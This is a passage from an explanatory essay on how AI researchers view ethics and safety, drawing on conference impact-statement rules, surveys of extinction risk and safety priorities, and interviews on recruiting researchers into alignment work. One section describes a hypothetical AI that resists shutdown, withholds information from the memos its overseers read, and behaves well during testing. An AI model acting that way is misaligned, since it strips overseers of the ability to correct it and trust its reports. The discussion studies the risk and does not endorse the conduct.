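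To classify the teams, Markus and colleagues looked up every author's earlier publications. An author counted as a computer scientist if at least 90% of those publications were in computer science or engineering. To measure what the papers were about, they had two assistants label about 1,000 sentences according to whether each expressed an ethical value or a social concern. They then trained a program to label sentences the same way and ran it on the abstracts, introductions and conclusions. They also had a language model extract each paper's main research question, which they classified in the same way.

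Mixed teams wrote more about society than computer scientists did alone. In papers with at least one author from the social sciences or humanities and none from the natural sciences or medicine, 20.9% of the sentences expressed societal concerns, compared with 7.8% in papers by computer scientists alone. The main question concerned society in 35% of the first group of papers and 8% of the second. But the mixed teams' share of all writing about societal concerns fell from 25.7% in 2014 to 3.8% in 2024, while the share from teams made up only of computer scientists rose from 49.0% to 71.2%.

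Computer scientists working alone wrote a growing share of the papers on social questions, though their proportion of all papers hardly changed over the decade. This means they were devoting more of their own papers to social questions. Markus and colleagues suggest that conference rules and workshops may have encouraged this, or that researchers turned to practical applications once their methods worked well. A third possibility is that some of the people counted as computer scientists because of their publication records are really social scientists.

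The measure is too broad to show which of these explanations is right. It covers fairness and privacy but also medical imaging and hate speech detection, so a team that builds a better scanner counts as socially concerned even if it never considers a possible harm. The software also failed to extract the abstract from 86% of the papers, so much of the result must depend on introductions and conclusions. Birhane and colleagues had found that authors tend to mention real-world uses in the introduction and rarely return to them.

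Markus and colleagues found no clear trend between 2014 and 2024 in the overall proportion of writing about society, although the NeurIPS statement and the checklists were both introduced in the second half of that period. This also counts against the idea that the conference rules transformed the field. Their collection extends well beyond NeurIPS, and a separate impact statement would usually fall outside the sections they analysed. But if compulsory statements had led many researchers to choose different problems, we would expect at least some increase in writing about society in their introductions.

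Some computer scientists take up social questions without social scientists, which is evidence against the view that the field despises such questions. They may not handle them well, however, because someone trained to improve accuracy on a dataset may treat fairness as one more number to improve, and a team without a social scientist has nobody to object.

### How long norms take

Defenders of writing about ethics in papers reply that critics have judged the practice too soon. Hecht and colleagues predicted in 2018 that norms would take a long time to develop and that some authors would copy stock phrases. They thought even stock phrases would be better than never mentioning harm. Ashurst and colleagues argue that one year, with little guidance and few examples, was too short to show what the NeurIPS statement might have achieved. On this view, the conference dropped the statement just as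 authors were learning how to write one.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who dismisses the idea because the first statements were short. Students most need to acquire the habit, and a student who wrote a first statement in 2020 may only now be choosing projects for a laboratory. There are some signs of change, at least among reviewers, more of whom now treat ethical objections as part of their job. ICLR reviewers flagged 107 papers for ethics review in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026, although the conference's growth probably explains part of the increase.

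As researchers get used to a rule, they may also put less thought into following it. One of Abuhamad and Rheault's respondents expected the statements to become a formality because authors could look at earlier papers for "inspiration". The one-line answers on recent checklists suggest this prediction was reasonable. The 446 ICLR resubmissions are also more recent than the first NeurIPS statements, and most of their authors still left the research unchanged.

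Medicine and psychology provide a more hopeful precedent for compulsory ethics review. Universities have long required researchers in these fields to get an ethics board's approval before experimenting on people. Researchers complain that the boards are slow, bureaucratic and inconsistent, but surveys cited by Prunkl and colleagues suggest that researchers generally consider the boards useful and necessary. These boards have an easier task, however, because they consider harm to a study's participants rather than the eventual effects of a discovery. They can also stop a project before it starts. Nishi and colleagues want conferences to move toward earlier review by assessing the ethics of a project before researchers submit the full paper. They would also require researchers who resubmit a rejected paper to disclose any earlier ethics flags.

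## What do AI researchers say about ethics and safety in surveys?

In surveys, AI researchers can say what they think about ethics without the risk that reviewers will reject their paper. Thousands have done so since 2016, but the best-known results seem to contradict each other. In a 2023 survey, 70% of researchers wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority, and half put the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5% or more. In another survey a year later, only about 3% named existential risk (catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI) as their biggest worry.

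### Weapons, trust and safety in 2019

In September and October 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 of them (17%) answered at least some questions. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 68% wanted AI safety to have higher priority. The survey described safety broadly, as work on making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. That would include making an image classifier more reliable, so a researcher could favor prioritizing safety more without thinking about long-term risk. Only 3% had never heard of AI safety, and 15% chose "very familiar", the option for people who had worked on it.

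Respondents were also concerned about the effects of existing systems. Zhang and colleagues asked how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage each of 13 issues over the next ten years. The five issues researchers rated highest were bias in criminal justice, the safety of autonomous vehicles, failures of critical AI systems, data privacy and mass surveillance. They considered value alignment (defined in the questionnaire as AI systems being safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values) less important than the American public did.

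Most researchers surveyed (59%) agreed that machine learning institutions should practise "pre-publication review", a strong norm or policy of seriously discussing the ethics of publishing work that might do harm. Only 20% agreed strongly. Most (84%) also thought that authors must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. A laboratory could therefore satisfy most of them by describing its methods without releasing the model.

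Zhang and colleagues also asked researchers how much they trusted various organizations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organizations scored above 2, the European Union 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Facebook scored lowest among American technology companies. Researchers working in the United States gave the U.S. military 0.73, compared with 1.56 from the American public. The researchers surveyed in 2019 seem to have been fairly comfortable with oversight, at least by other scientists, whereas in 1976 McCarthy had feared committees with power over research.

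Respondents had the strongest moral objections to weapons work. 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control, compared with 20% for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6% for military logistics. After Google employees protested against Project Maven, a computer vision contract with the US Department of Defense, the company decided not to renew it, and 59% of respondents supported that decision. These answers are hard to reconcile with the belief that research is neutral and that responsibility begins with the user, because people who believed this would have little reason to object to a colleague's project.

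Zhang and colleagues asked opponents of work on lethal autonomous weapons what they would do if their own organization took it up. Of everyone who answered, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Respondents did not have to act on their answers, so these figures are better evidence of how strongly they felt than of how many would leave.

### The AI Impacts surveys

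AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed authors from leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 results. In 2022, 738 people responded, 17% of those contacted. For 2023, AI Impacts expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, contacted about 20,000 people and received 2,778 responses (15%). Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in late 2025 that the 2024 results were "coming soon".

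The 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys used a narrower definition of safety research than Zhang's. It covers research aimed mainly at minimizing the risks of AI systems, beyond any reduction in risk that comes from making the systems more capable. Respondents rated how much society should prioritize such research compared with now. The share answering "more" or "much more" was 49% in 2016, 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

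Respondents were asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided a probability of 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023 the median for the worst outcome was 5%, and the mean was 9% because a minority gave much higher figures. Of the respondents, 38% gave it at least a 10% chance.

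About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. A researcher's general optimism about AI is therefore a poor guide to whether they take the risk of catastrophe seriously.

Grace and colleagues also asked directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", randomly giving each respondent one of three versions of the question. The median answer was 5% for the chance that AI advances would cause this at all, 5% for the chance that they would cause it within 100 years, and 10% for the chance that it would happen because people could not control advanced AI systems.

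The answers to the first and third versions can't both be right, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. The 5% figure is best read as "unlikely, but not negligible".

Answers about timing depended at least as much on wording. Researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but an even chance that machines could take over every occupation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of almost 70 years, though they acknowledge that the two events are nearly the same.

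Most researchers thought dangers other than extinction deserved concern. Given eleven scenarios for the next 30 years, 86% thought that false information such as deepfakes warranted "substantial" or "extreme" concern. 79% said the same of the manipulation of public opinion, 73% of authoritarian control of populations and 71% of worsening inequality. Asked how far concern about future risks from AI was due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". A researcher may well believe both that there is a real danger and that most people who talk about it don't understand it. Several members of the 2009 AAAI panel had been similarly wary of outsiders.

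### Does the AI Impacts survey inflate concern?

Several researchers criticized the 2023 survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined his invitation after reading the questions. He objected that many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. He did not think most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen. He thought such vague speculation distracted from more urgent problems.

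Other critics pointed to the survey's funding. AI Impacts has received money from organizations linked to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good possible and has made preventing AI catastrophe one of its main causes. Grace replied that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think, and that she had written up arguments against the idea that AI will cause human extinction. The funding is a reason to examine the survey's questions closely, but it doesn't show that the answers are wrong.

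The other main criticism is non-response bias. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suggested that unconcerned researchers might not have opened the survey and would have answered differently. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and speculated that people who got less email or strongly wanted to be heard were more likely to reply. She also noted that the sample left out the main AI ethics conferences.

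AI Impacts has a fairly strong answer to the concern about non-response bias. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50, which gave unconcerned people a reason to take part. About 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it, so few can have quit because of the questions on extinction. Grace also separately analyzed respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part to express alarm, and their median was also 5%.

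This check rules out the theory that the 5% came from people already deeply worried about AI. But it doesn't capture the views of people who refused to take part because they disliked the questions. Dietterich refused for this reason, though he cared enough about safety to sign the 2015 open letter. The check also makes the complaint about framing more serious. If people who barely remember thinking about the subject give the same number as everyone else, many of them probably made it up when they read the question.

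*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an extreme case of self-selection, an audience at Harvard University that answered a version of the AI Impacts extinction question before the event began. Their mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. Part of the gap may come from small changes in wording, from answers given in ranges rather than exact numbers, and from the two years between the surveys. Still, if people as worried as this audience had dominated the AI Impacts sample, its median would have been far above 5%.

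A survey team can also deal with Dietterich's objection by including its assumptions in the question. In a survey in May and June 2026, described in its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters how likely various harms were under specific scenarios of AI progress. Comparing the answers across scenarios gives some idea of how much of the risk forecasters attribute to rapid progress, without anyone having to accept that it will happen.

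### The University College London survey

Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) wanted to avoid asking researchers for predictions. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, they surveyed people who had posted AI papers online since 2020, including social scientists and researchers who use AI in other sciences. They offered no payment. Their response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, and about 5% of the people invited finished it. They analysed 4,260 responses, or about 4% of those invited, and AI Impacts uses this lower rate when it compares the two surveys. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 15% of the people invited started and 14% finished.

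In one survey, AI researchers gave 3,718 written answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The answers were sorted into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). The public's poor understanding of AI, general effects on society, and hype came next, with about 5% each. Existential risk had 3.4%.

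*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a Responsible AI UK summary by the UCL team, answers "Our survey suggests not". The survey doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Respondents could name only one worry and there were 51 categories, so nearly every worry got a small share. Privacy got 4.0% and inequality 3.8%, hardly more than existential risk, but that doesn't mean AI researchers are unconcerned about privacy.

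The categories also split long-term risk into several parts. "Alignment and control" had 4.0%, "advanced AI" 2.0%, unspecified fears about safety 1.6% and "disempowerment" 1.0%. Adding these to existential risk gives 12%, slightly more than malicious use alone. This is an upper limit because some answers fell into more than one category and some were not about catastrophe. Grouping the related categories of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use gives nearly a quarter of the answers, so the main finding that most researchers worry more about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself still holds.

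Two-thirds of the researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world impacts, and only one in four thought that companies should be free to train their models on any publicly available text or images. These answers make it less likely that the previous finding shows researchers blaming users and absolving themselves, like Widder and Nafus's engineer with the pipe-making machine. O'Donovan and colleagues had expected more researchers to pass responsibility on to users. It is unclear whether the statement about creators covers someone who invents a general method but never builds a product.

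Researchers were much more positive about AI than the public. 9% of researchers thought its risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of people in a British survey. According to Tech Brew (2025), four in ten researchers disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed.

About half of respondents (51%) considered AGI inevitable, though the survey left the term undefined. These researchers were more likely than the rest to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%), and much less likely to name hype (2% versus 10%). But they were also more likely to want AI developed as fast as possible. As with Moravec and McAllester, expecting very powerful machines did not necessarily make people cautious.

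### Worry, probability and priority

The results from AI Impacts and UCL can all be true because they measure different things. This table shows how, using an invented group of 100 researchers and entirely made-up numbers.

| Chance they give to AI causing human extinction | Researchers | Name it as their greatest worry | Want more safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5% | 52 | 0 | 45 |
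| 1% | 45 | 0 | 22 |
| Whole group | 100 | 3 | 70 |

The median estimate of the chance of human extinction in this group is 5%, 70% want more safety research, and 3% name extinction as their greatest worry. A journalist could accurately report either that researchers see a one-in-twenty chance of human extinction or that 97% of them worry more about something else.

A hypothetical researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 5% might worry most about misinformation because she thinks it is already damaging elections. She considers extinction unlikely and far off, but would like someone to study it. A colleague who puts the risk at 1% might want more safety research because he works on driverless cars and has seen them fail.

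A sceptic could object that these answers are consistent but not sincere. A 5% chance that everyone dies is an enormous danger, and a person who believed it would hardly worry more about fake videos than about that. On this view, researchers showed what they care about when they answered the open question, and gave the 5% figure only because they were asked for a number. This is a serious objection, and the identical median among people who had hardly thought about the subject supports it.

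But how much people worry about an outcome does not depend only on its probability and harm. Many people worry more about losing their job than about nuclear war, yet would answer sincerely if asked how likely a nuclear war is. Two of the three AI Impacts extinction questions also set no deadline, while a question about what worries someone can easily be read as being about the present. The sceptic is probably right that many respondents did not think carefully before choosing 5%, but that does not mean they privately believed the chance was zero.

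Some of the disagreement comes from the wording of questions rather than their type. In the 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers, answered by 327 people (about 5% of those eligible), 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. "Plausible" is vague, so a researcher who thinks the chance is 5% could reasonably agree or disagree.

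### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

In a poll from October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, 37.9% said the main danger over the next ten years was malicious use, and 28.2% chose economic and political effects such as the concentration of power. Fewer chose alignment, yet more than four in ten of the same group put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more.

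The poll is too small to show much else, since even a perfectly random sample of 103 has a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points. In this sample, almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models and another 15.7% wanted to pause it. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* adds that 48.5% expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run, and that 22.3% thought AGI already existed.

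*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a larger and more careful study, surveyed 272 AI experts about 24 risks in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's responses. Assuming AI development continued as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. Assuming practical safeguards, they still put five above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power.

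These probabilities cover only about five years and look far more alarming than those from AI Impacts, but "catastrophic" here included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A severe cyberattack could cause financial losses on that scale without killing many people. The list of five also mixes concerns typical of AI safety with others typical of AI ethics, which suggests that experts do not have to choose between the two fields when they rate each risk separately, whereas the UCL question forced them to choose.

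The experts assigned the most responsibility for addressing the risks to companies that develop general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the general public the most vulnerable. The result for developers agrees with the UCL finding on creators' responsibility. However, "developers" in this study are organizations, so an individual researcher could endorse the answer without feeling that it applied to them.

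### What changed after 2016

Few of these results can show a trend, because most teams asked their questions only once or changed the wording. The surveys by AI Impacts are the main exception, and Zhang's team repeated some of AI Impacts' questions in 2019.

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% (broader definition) | 68% | 70% |
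| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | 2061 | – | 2060 | 2047 |

Support for safety research rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022. Both figures use the same definition of safety research, and the increase is too large to be a sampling accident, even though only 167 people answered the question in 2016. The 2019 figure was also 68%, but it is not comparable because Zhang and colleagues had revised the definition after consulting safety researchers. They warn that this may account for some of the apparent growth since 2016, for which they give a slightly lower figure of 47%. The identical figures for 2019 and 2022 therefore do not show that support had levelled off by 2019.

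Respondents also judged how much priority safety research should get relative to what it had at the time. In 2016 the field had barely begun. By 2023 there was much more safety research, so the same answer meant wanting a higher total. Support could therefore have grown more than the percentages did.

Researchers came to favour safety research without becoming more convinced that AI would end in disaster. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three AI Impacts surveys (2016, 2022 and 2023) and 2% in the 2019 survey. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. The median for an extremely good outcome also fell, from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022.

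Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' expected date for high-level machine intelligence moved closer by one year, and support for safety research rose by 19 points. Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became popular, the date moved closer by 13 years, and support rose by two points, which is within the margin of error. If safety had seemed unimportant mainly because advanced AI seemed far away, support should have grown more in the second period.

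This suggests, but doesn't prove, that expected timelines weren't the main cause of the change in opinion. With 68% already in favour, there were fewer people left to persuade in 2023, and opinions may take more than a year to catch up with forecasts. The forecasts are also erratic, as the gap between those for tasks and those for occupations shows. But attitudes changed more in the years when safety research was becoming an established topic, which could be explained at least as well by researchers having workable problems to study or by the profession coming to accept the work.

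### From support to work

A researcher can agree that society should give safety research more priority without committing to anything. The question leaves out what society would give up, who would do the research and whether the respondent might do some of it. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers what they would personally do about military projects, but not what they would do about safety.

Grace and colleagues came closer to asking about uptake with questions on Russell's warning about machines that take their instructions too literally. In 2023, 54% of respondents said this was a very important problem or among the most important in the field. A majority also thought it was harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally rate working on it today as more valuable than working on other AI problems.

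This question is a better guide to what researchers will do because it compares alignment with other research, and working on one takes time from the other. The answers also fit some other explanations for slow uptake better than they fit contempt for ethics. Someone who thinks the problem is important but not especially worth working on now may believe that the work is premature or that progress is too hard. The survey doesn't show which reason respondents had. Researchers rated the problem as more urgent in 2022 than in 2016, so this obstacle had begun to weaken.

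Support for ethics review shows a similar gap between opinion and practice. Most researchers in the 2019 survey favoured pre-publication review, yet two years later, when discussing impact had become optional, about two-thirds of NeurIPS papers left it out. The survey respondents and the NeurIPS authors were different groups, and many of the papers may have carried little risk. But a researcher can sincerely believe that institutions should review dangerous research and still avoid discussing impact in their own paper, because supporting review is easier than giving up the space.

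## What persuades a machine learning researcher to take up safety work?

In February and March 2022, several months before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates asked 97 AI researchers whether they would work on alignment themselves, a question the large surveys had left open. Gates wanted to bring more people into AI safety research. Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes, long enough to explain two arguments for worrying about advanced AI and hear the researcher's objections. More than half the researchers accepted each argument at some point, but most of those willing to discuss working on the problem said they would not do it.

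### An AI that runs a company

According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 of the researchers at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and added five on recommendation. They were mostly young academics, with a median age of about 30, and 38 were doctoral students. Random selection does not remove non-response bias, because people with no interest in the future of AI could decline to spend an hour discussing it.

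Gates first asked when, if ever, people would build systems able to replace all current human jobs. At some point in the conversation, 73 of the 97 said that this would happen, but only about a third of them expected it within 50 years. Gates then asked them to imagine an AI running a company whose owner tells it to maximize profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. The scenario resembles Wiener's bottle factory, but with a much more capable system in charge. The alignment argument was that engineers struggle to translate human values and intentions into goals that a machine can optimize, so such a system would fail to do exactly what its designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

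Gates also presented the argument from instrumental convergence, in which an AI notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down, so it tries to stop them. If people approve its plans based on a one-page memo, the AI may leave out whatever would make them refuse.

Each argument persuaded 55 people, though not the same 55. These counts are generous because Gates and Maheen Shermohammed, who analysed the transcripts, included anyone who ever called an argument valid. At some point 58 people called the alignment argument invalid, so at least 18 must have said both in the same conversation. One person labelled most of the transcripts, and nobody systematically checked the labels, so small differences in these data mean little.

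Some researchers who rejected the alignment argument expected engineers to solve such problems as a normal part of developing AI, or to catch them in testing before release. Others thought that nobody would design the goal so badly, that a machine need not be perfectly aligned, or that humans have alignment problems too. Their most common replies to instrumental convergence were that designers would choose a goal that did not lead to such behaviour, and that people or other AI systems would supervise the machine.

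Most of these are engineers' objections, and the one about testing is reasonable for ordinary software. It is weaker for a system that withholds information from its supervisors, as the AI in Gates's example does with its memo, because such a system might also behave well during a test. The objection that designers would choose a better goal resembles Samuel's 1960 reply to Wiener. But Samuel granted that a machine can have "subsidiary intentions" derived from its instructions, and instrumental convergence is the claim that nearly any goal produces some. The comparison with human beings is fair only while an AI has about as much power as a person. An AI can be copied a thousand times, so it could do more damage than a dishonest chief executive.

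Seventeen people said misuse of AI worried them more than misalignment, and 11 considered other large-scale risks more dangerous than AGI. None of the common objections was that moral questions have no place in research. When Gates asked what they would change about their colleagues' views of AI, 18 of the 41 who answered said they wanted colleagues to care more about ethics or safety, which was the most common answer.

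### Reasons for saying no

Fifty-five researchers answered a question about working on alignment. Three were already doing so, 13 were possibly interested, 35 said no, and four gave answers that were hard to classify. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need more knowledge, a more specific research question or some incentive. Those who said no had other priorities, interests or skills, and did not think the problem was theirs to address. Some wanted to see an example of the danger in a current system. Others felt too far from the forefront of research to be useful.

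Gates, in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, suggests that many researchers took the question more narrowly than intended, as being about whether they had enough freedom to take on an alignment project related to their existing research. A researcher who has spent five years on medical images can agree that alignment is important and still not know how to work on it. Gates recommends offering such people concrete problems close to their own work, because general philosophical ideas don't give them anything to start on.

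This supports the explanation that researchers lacked workable problems, and gives some support to the one about careers. The answer that alignment was not their problem is harder to interpret. It resembles the attitude of engineers who leave ethics to the client, but it also fits the normal division of labour in science, where a computer vision specialist leaves most problems to others. That division fails only if nobody else is working on the problem. Many of Gates's interviewees assumed that companies, governments or society in general would deal with the dangers, although very few researchers were then working on alignment.

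Gates also found more interest in alignment work among people who expected AGI sooner, and describes the belief that AGI will happen as roughly a prerequisite for concern about its risks. All three people who already worked on alignment expected AGI within 50 years. Nobody who thought AGI would never happen was interested in alignment research, but only five of them gave a clear answer, because Gates tended not to ask this group about it.

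### From agreement to action

About five months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. The email asked whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had caused them to take any new action at work. The results, together with those from the interviews, look like the stages of a recruitment campaign:

| Result | Number | Out of | Share |
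|---|---|---|---|
| Called the alignment argument valid at some point | 55 | 97 people interviewed | 57% |
| Possibly interested in working on alignment | 13 | 55 who answered this question | 24% |
| Reported a lasting effect on beliefs | 42 | 82 who answered the email | 51% |
| Reported a new action at work | 12 | 82 who answered the email | 15% |

None of the percentages 57%, 24% and 15% is a share of the group in the row above. Their product, about 2%, is therefore not the share of researchers who go from hearing the argument to acting on it. The number 55 appears twice by coincidence. Only about two-thirds of the people who accepted the alignment argument gave a clear answer about working on alignment, and some people who rejected the argument also answered. Twelve people reported a new action, and three of them had never called the alignment argument valid.

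The 24% also covers only the researchers who were asked about alignment work. To avoid annoying people, Gates tended to skip the question with anyone who had dismissed the arguments or the prospect of AGI, so the share of interested researchers in the whole sample was probably lower.

Accepting the alignment argument made surprisingly little difference to interest in working on alignment. Among people with a clear answer on both points, 12 of the 37 who accepted the argument were interested in alignment work or already doing it, compared with 4 of the 13 who did not accept it, just under a third of each group. Gates often did not ask unpersuaded people about their interest, which may have hidden a difference, since the sceptics who were asked were probably the more open-minded ones. Still, many people who accepted the argument did not want to work on alignment.

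Stated interest predicted action even less well. None of the people who had said they were possibly interested reported a new action, but seven of the 28 who had said no and answered the email did. With so few people, this may be chance. It may also reflect how little the email required, since a new action could be as small as mentioning the subject to a colleague.

Researchers who reported a lasting effect on their beliefs had not necessarily become more worried. Among those who had called the alignment argument valid, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with 60% of the others. Some in the second group may have found the discussion interesting without being convinced, or may have become more confident in their objections. The researchers were also reporting to Gates, who had interviewed them, and there was no comparison group that discussed something else. The 15% who reported doing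 something new at work is promising for a single conversation, but it is not an estimate of how many people took up safety research.

### Talking to academics in Tübingen

Marius Hobbhahn had similar conversations, as a colleague rather than an interviewer, while studying for a doctorate in Tübingen. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) describes between 100 and 200 of them, with people ranging from bachelor's students to professors. Some were long discussions and others short exchanges in front of a poster. Most people were more open to his concerns than he had expected, and many asked how they could contribute. But even those who agreed that safety was a very big problem rarely changed what they did.

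Hobbhahn attributes much of this to academic careers. A doctoral student needs publications, and getting a good postdoctoral position takes more of them, preferably in prestigious venues and with many citations. His colleagues knew that academics often regarded safety research as "not serious" or "too abstract", and that it might not get published. Hobbhahn reports that they often cared most about finding a way to combine safety work with an academic career.

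Hobbhahn therefore looked for safety topics close to each person's current work. He suggested inverse reinforcement learning or reward design to people in reinforcement learning, and interpretability, the study of how a trained network works inside, to people who worked on neural networks. Some researchers, however, preferred to describe their existing project as safety research without changing it much, and he admits that he had done this himself. An increase in papers with "safety" in the title could therefore overstate uptake.

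People took him less seriously when he opened with human extinction. He compares their reaction to his own scepticism when someone claims, without a detailed explanation, that fertilizer will end civilization. They were more likely to be interested when he started with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of controlling or understanding a powerful model, and the discussion might reach extinction half an hour later. He also found that doctoral students and postdocs tended to ignore a blog post but take a paper seriously, even if it had not been peer reviewed.

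Moral arguments could work if they suited the listener. One reader of Hobbhahn's account, who had himself discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 academics, found that left-leaning colleagues responded to arguments about bias, unemployment and concentrated power, while libertarians worried about censorship and military misuse. Conservatives were often surprisingly receptive to arguments about human extinction. He and Hobbhahn both relied on memory, and neither kept a systematic count.

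Hobbhahn found postdocs and professors the most dismissive. He suggests that their status depended on their current field, that they had less reason to listen to a student, and that they had seen earlier waves of excitement about AI come to nothing. In Gates's data, researchers who accepted both arguments tended to have more citations and work at higher-ranked universities. The two findings are compatible, since a doctoral student can be junior and still work at a top university. Both are shaky, though, because Hobbhahn had spoken to only a handful of professors, and Gates's analysis tested many correlations, including the one with university rank, without correcting for the chance that some would look strong by accident.

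In a later comment, Hobbhahn estimated that probably fewer than one in ten of the people he talked to meaningfully changed their actions, which he said was more than he had anticipated. By then he was talking mostly to politicians, journalists and members of civil society, so the figure does not apply to machine learning researchers.

### The readings that researchers liked

In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (late 2022), Gates and Collin Burns tested which introductions to AI safety appealed most to machine learning researchers. About 28 randomly selected authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR went through eight short texts and talks, rating from 1 to 7 how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

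The favourite was *More Is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Next came Gates's own talk about the 97 interviews and an essay by Sam Bowman on why language researchers should engage with safety. Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine* was in the middle. The bottom two were an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning and, in last place, a talk by Joe Carlsmith on the existential risk from power-seeking AI. People already concerned about AI risk tended to admire both.

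In their written comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and for more from AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on existential risk or fear. Hobbhahn heard similar views in Tübingen, and Krueger remembers colleagues who dismissed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as "philosophy".

Readers of Gates and Burns soon pointed out that the best-liked texts were less insistent about catastrophe, and that Steinhardt's posts hardly discussed alignment. A researcher could agree with every word of them without changing what they work on. If so, the ratings show which texts are least objectionable, and recruiting with those texts may attract people to topics that have little to do with long-term risk. Gates's talk is evidence against the strongest version of this worry, because it dealt with alignment and existential risk throughout and was still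 rated near the top. But it was about what other machine learning researchers thought of the arguments, which may have made it easier to accept.

The study cannot settle this, because Gates and Burns did not ask whether any of the texts had changed a participant's mind. Participants also knew who had written each text and read them in a set order, either of which may have partly influenced the results. Giving different readers the same text under different names would show how much reputation mattered. The sample was too small to rank texts with similar scores. When participants rated how much they liked each text, Steinhardt's posts averaged 5.7 and Gates's talk 5.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

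One reader made the more basic complaint that Gates and Burns seemed to assume that the arguments were correct and only their presentation needed work, whereas knowledgeable researchers might have good reasons for their different priorities. This is a fair criticism of much of the effort to recruit researchers, though less so of Gates, whose interviews had recorded those reasons at length. A researcher who asks for evidence instead of a thought experiment is applying the field's standard for every other claim. But a warning about future systems has to rely partly on reasoning, because direct evidence of a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it.

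### Does ignorance cause unconcern?

Severin Field based a survey on the objections in 42 of Gates's transcripts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports answers from 111 people, about 10% of those he contacted. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Most respondents were academics who had published at NeurIPS, and about ten were safety researchers, mainly from a fellowship programme in Cambridge that Field also belonged to. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

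Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. But 43% said that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that these risks are overstated.

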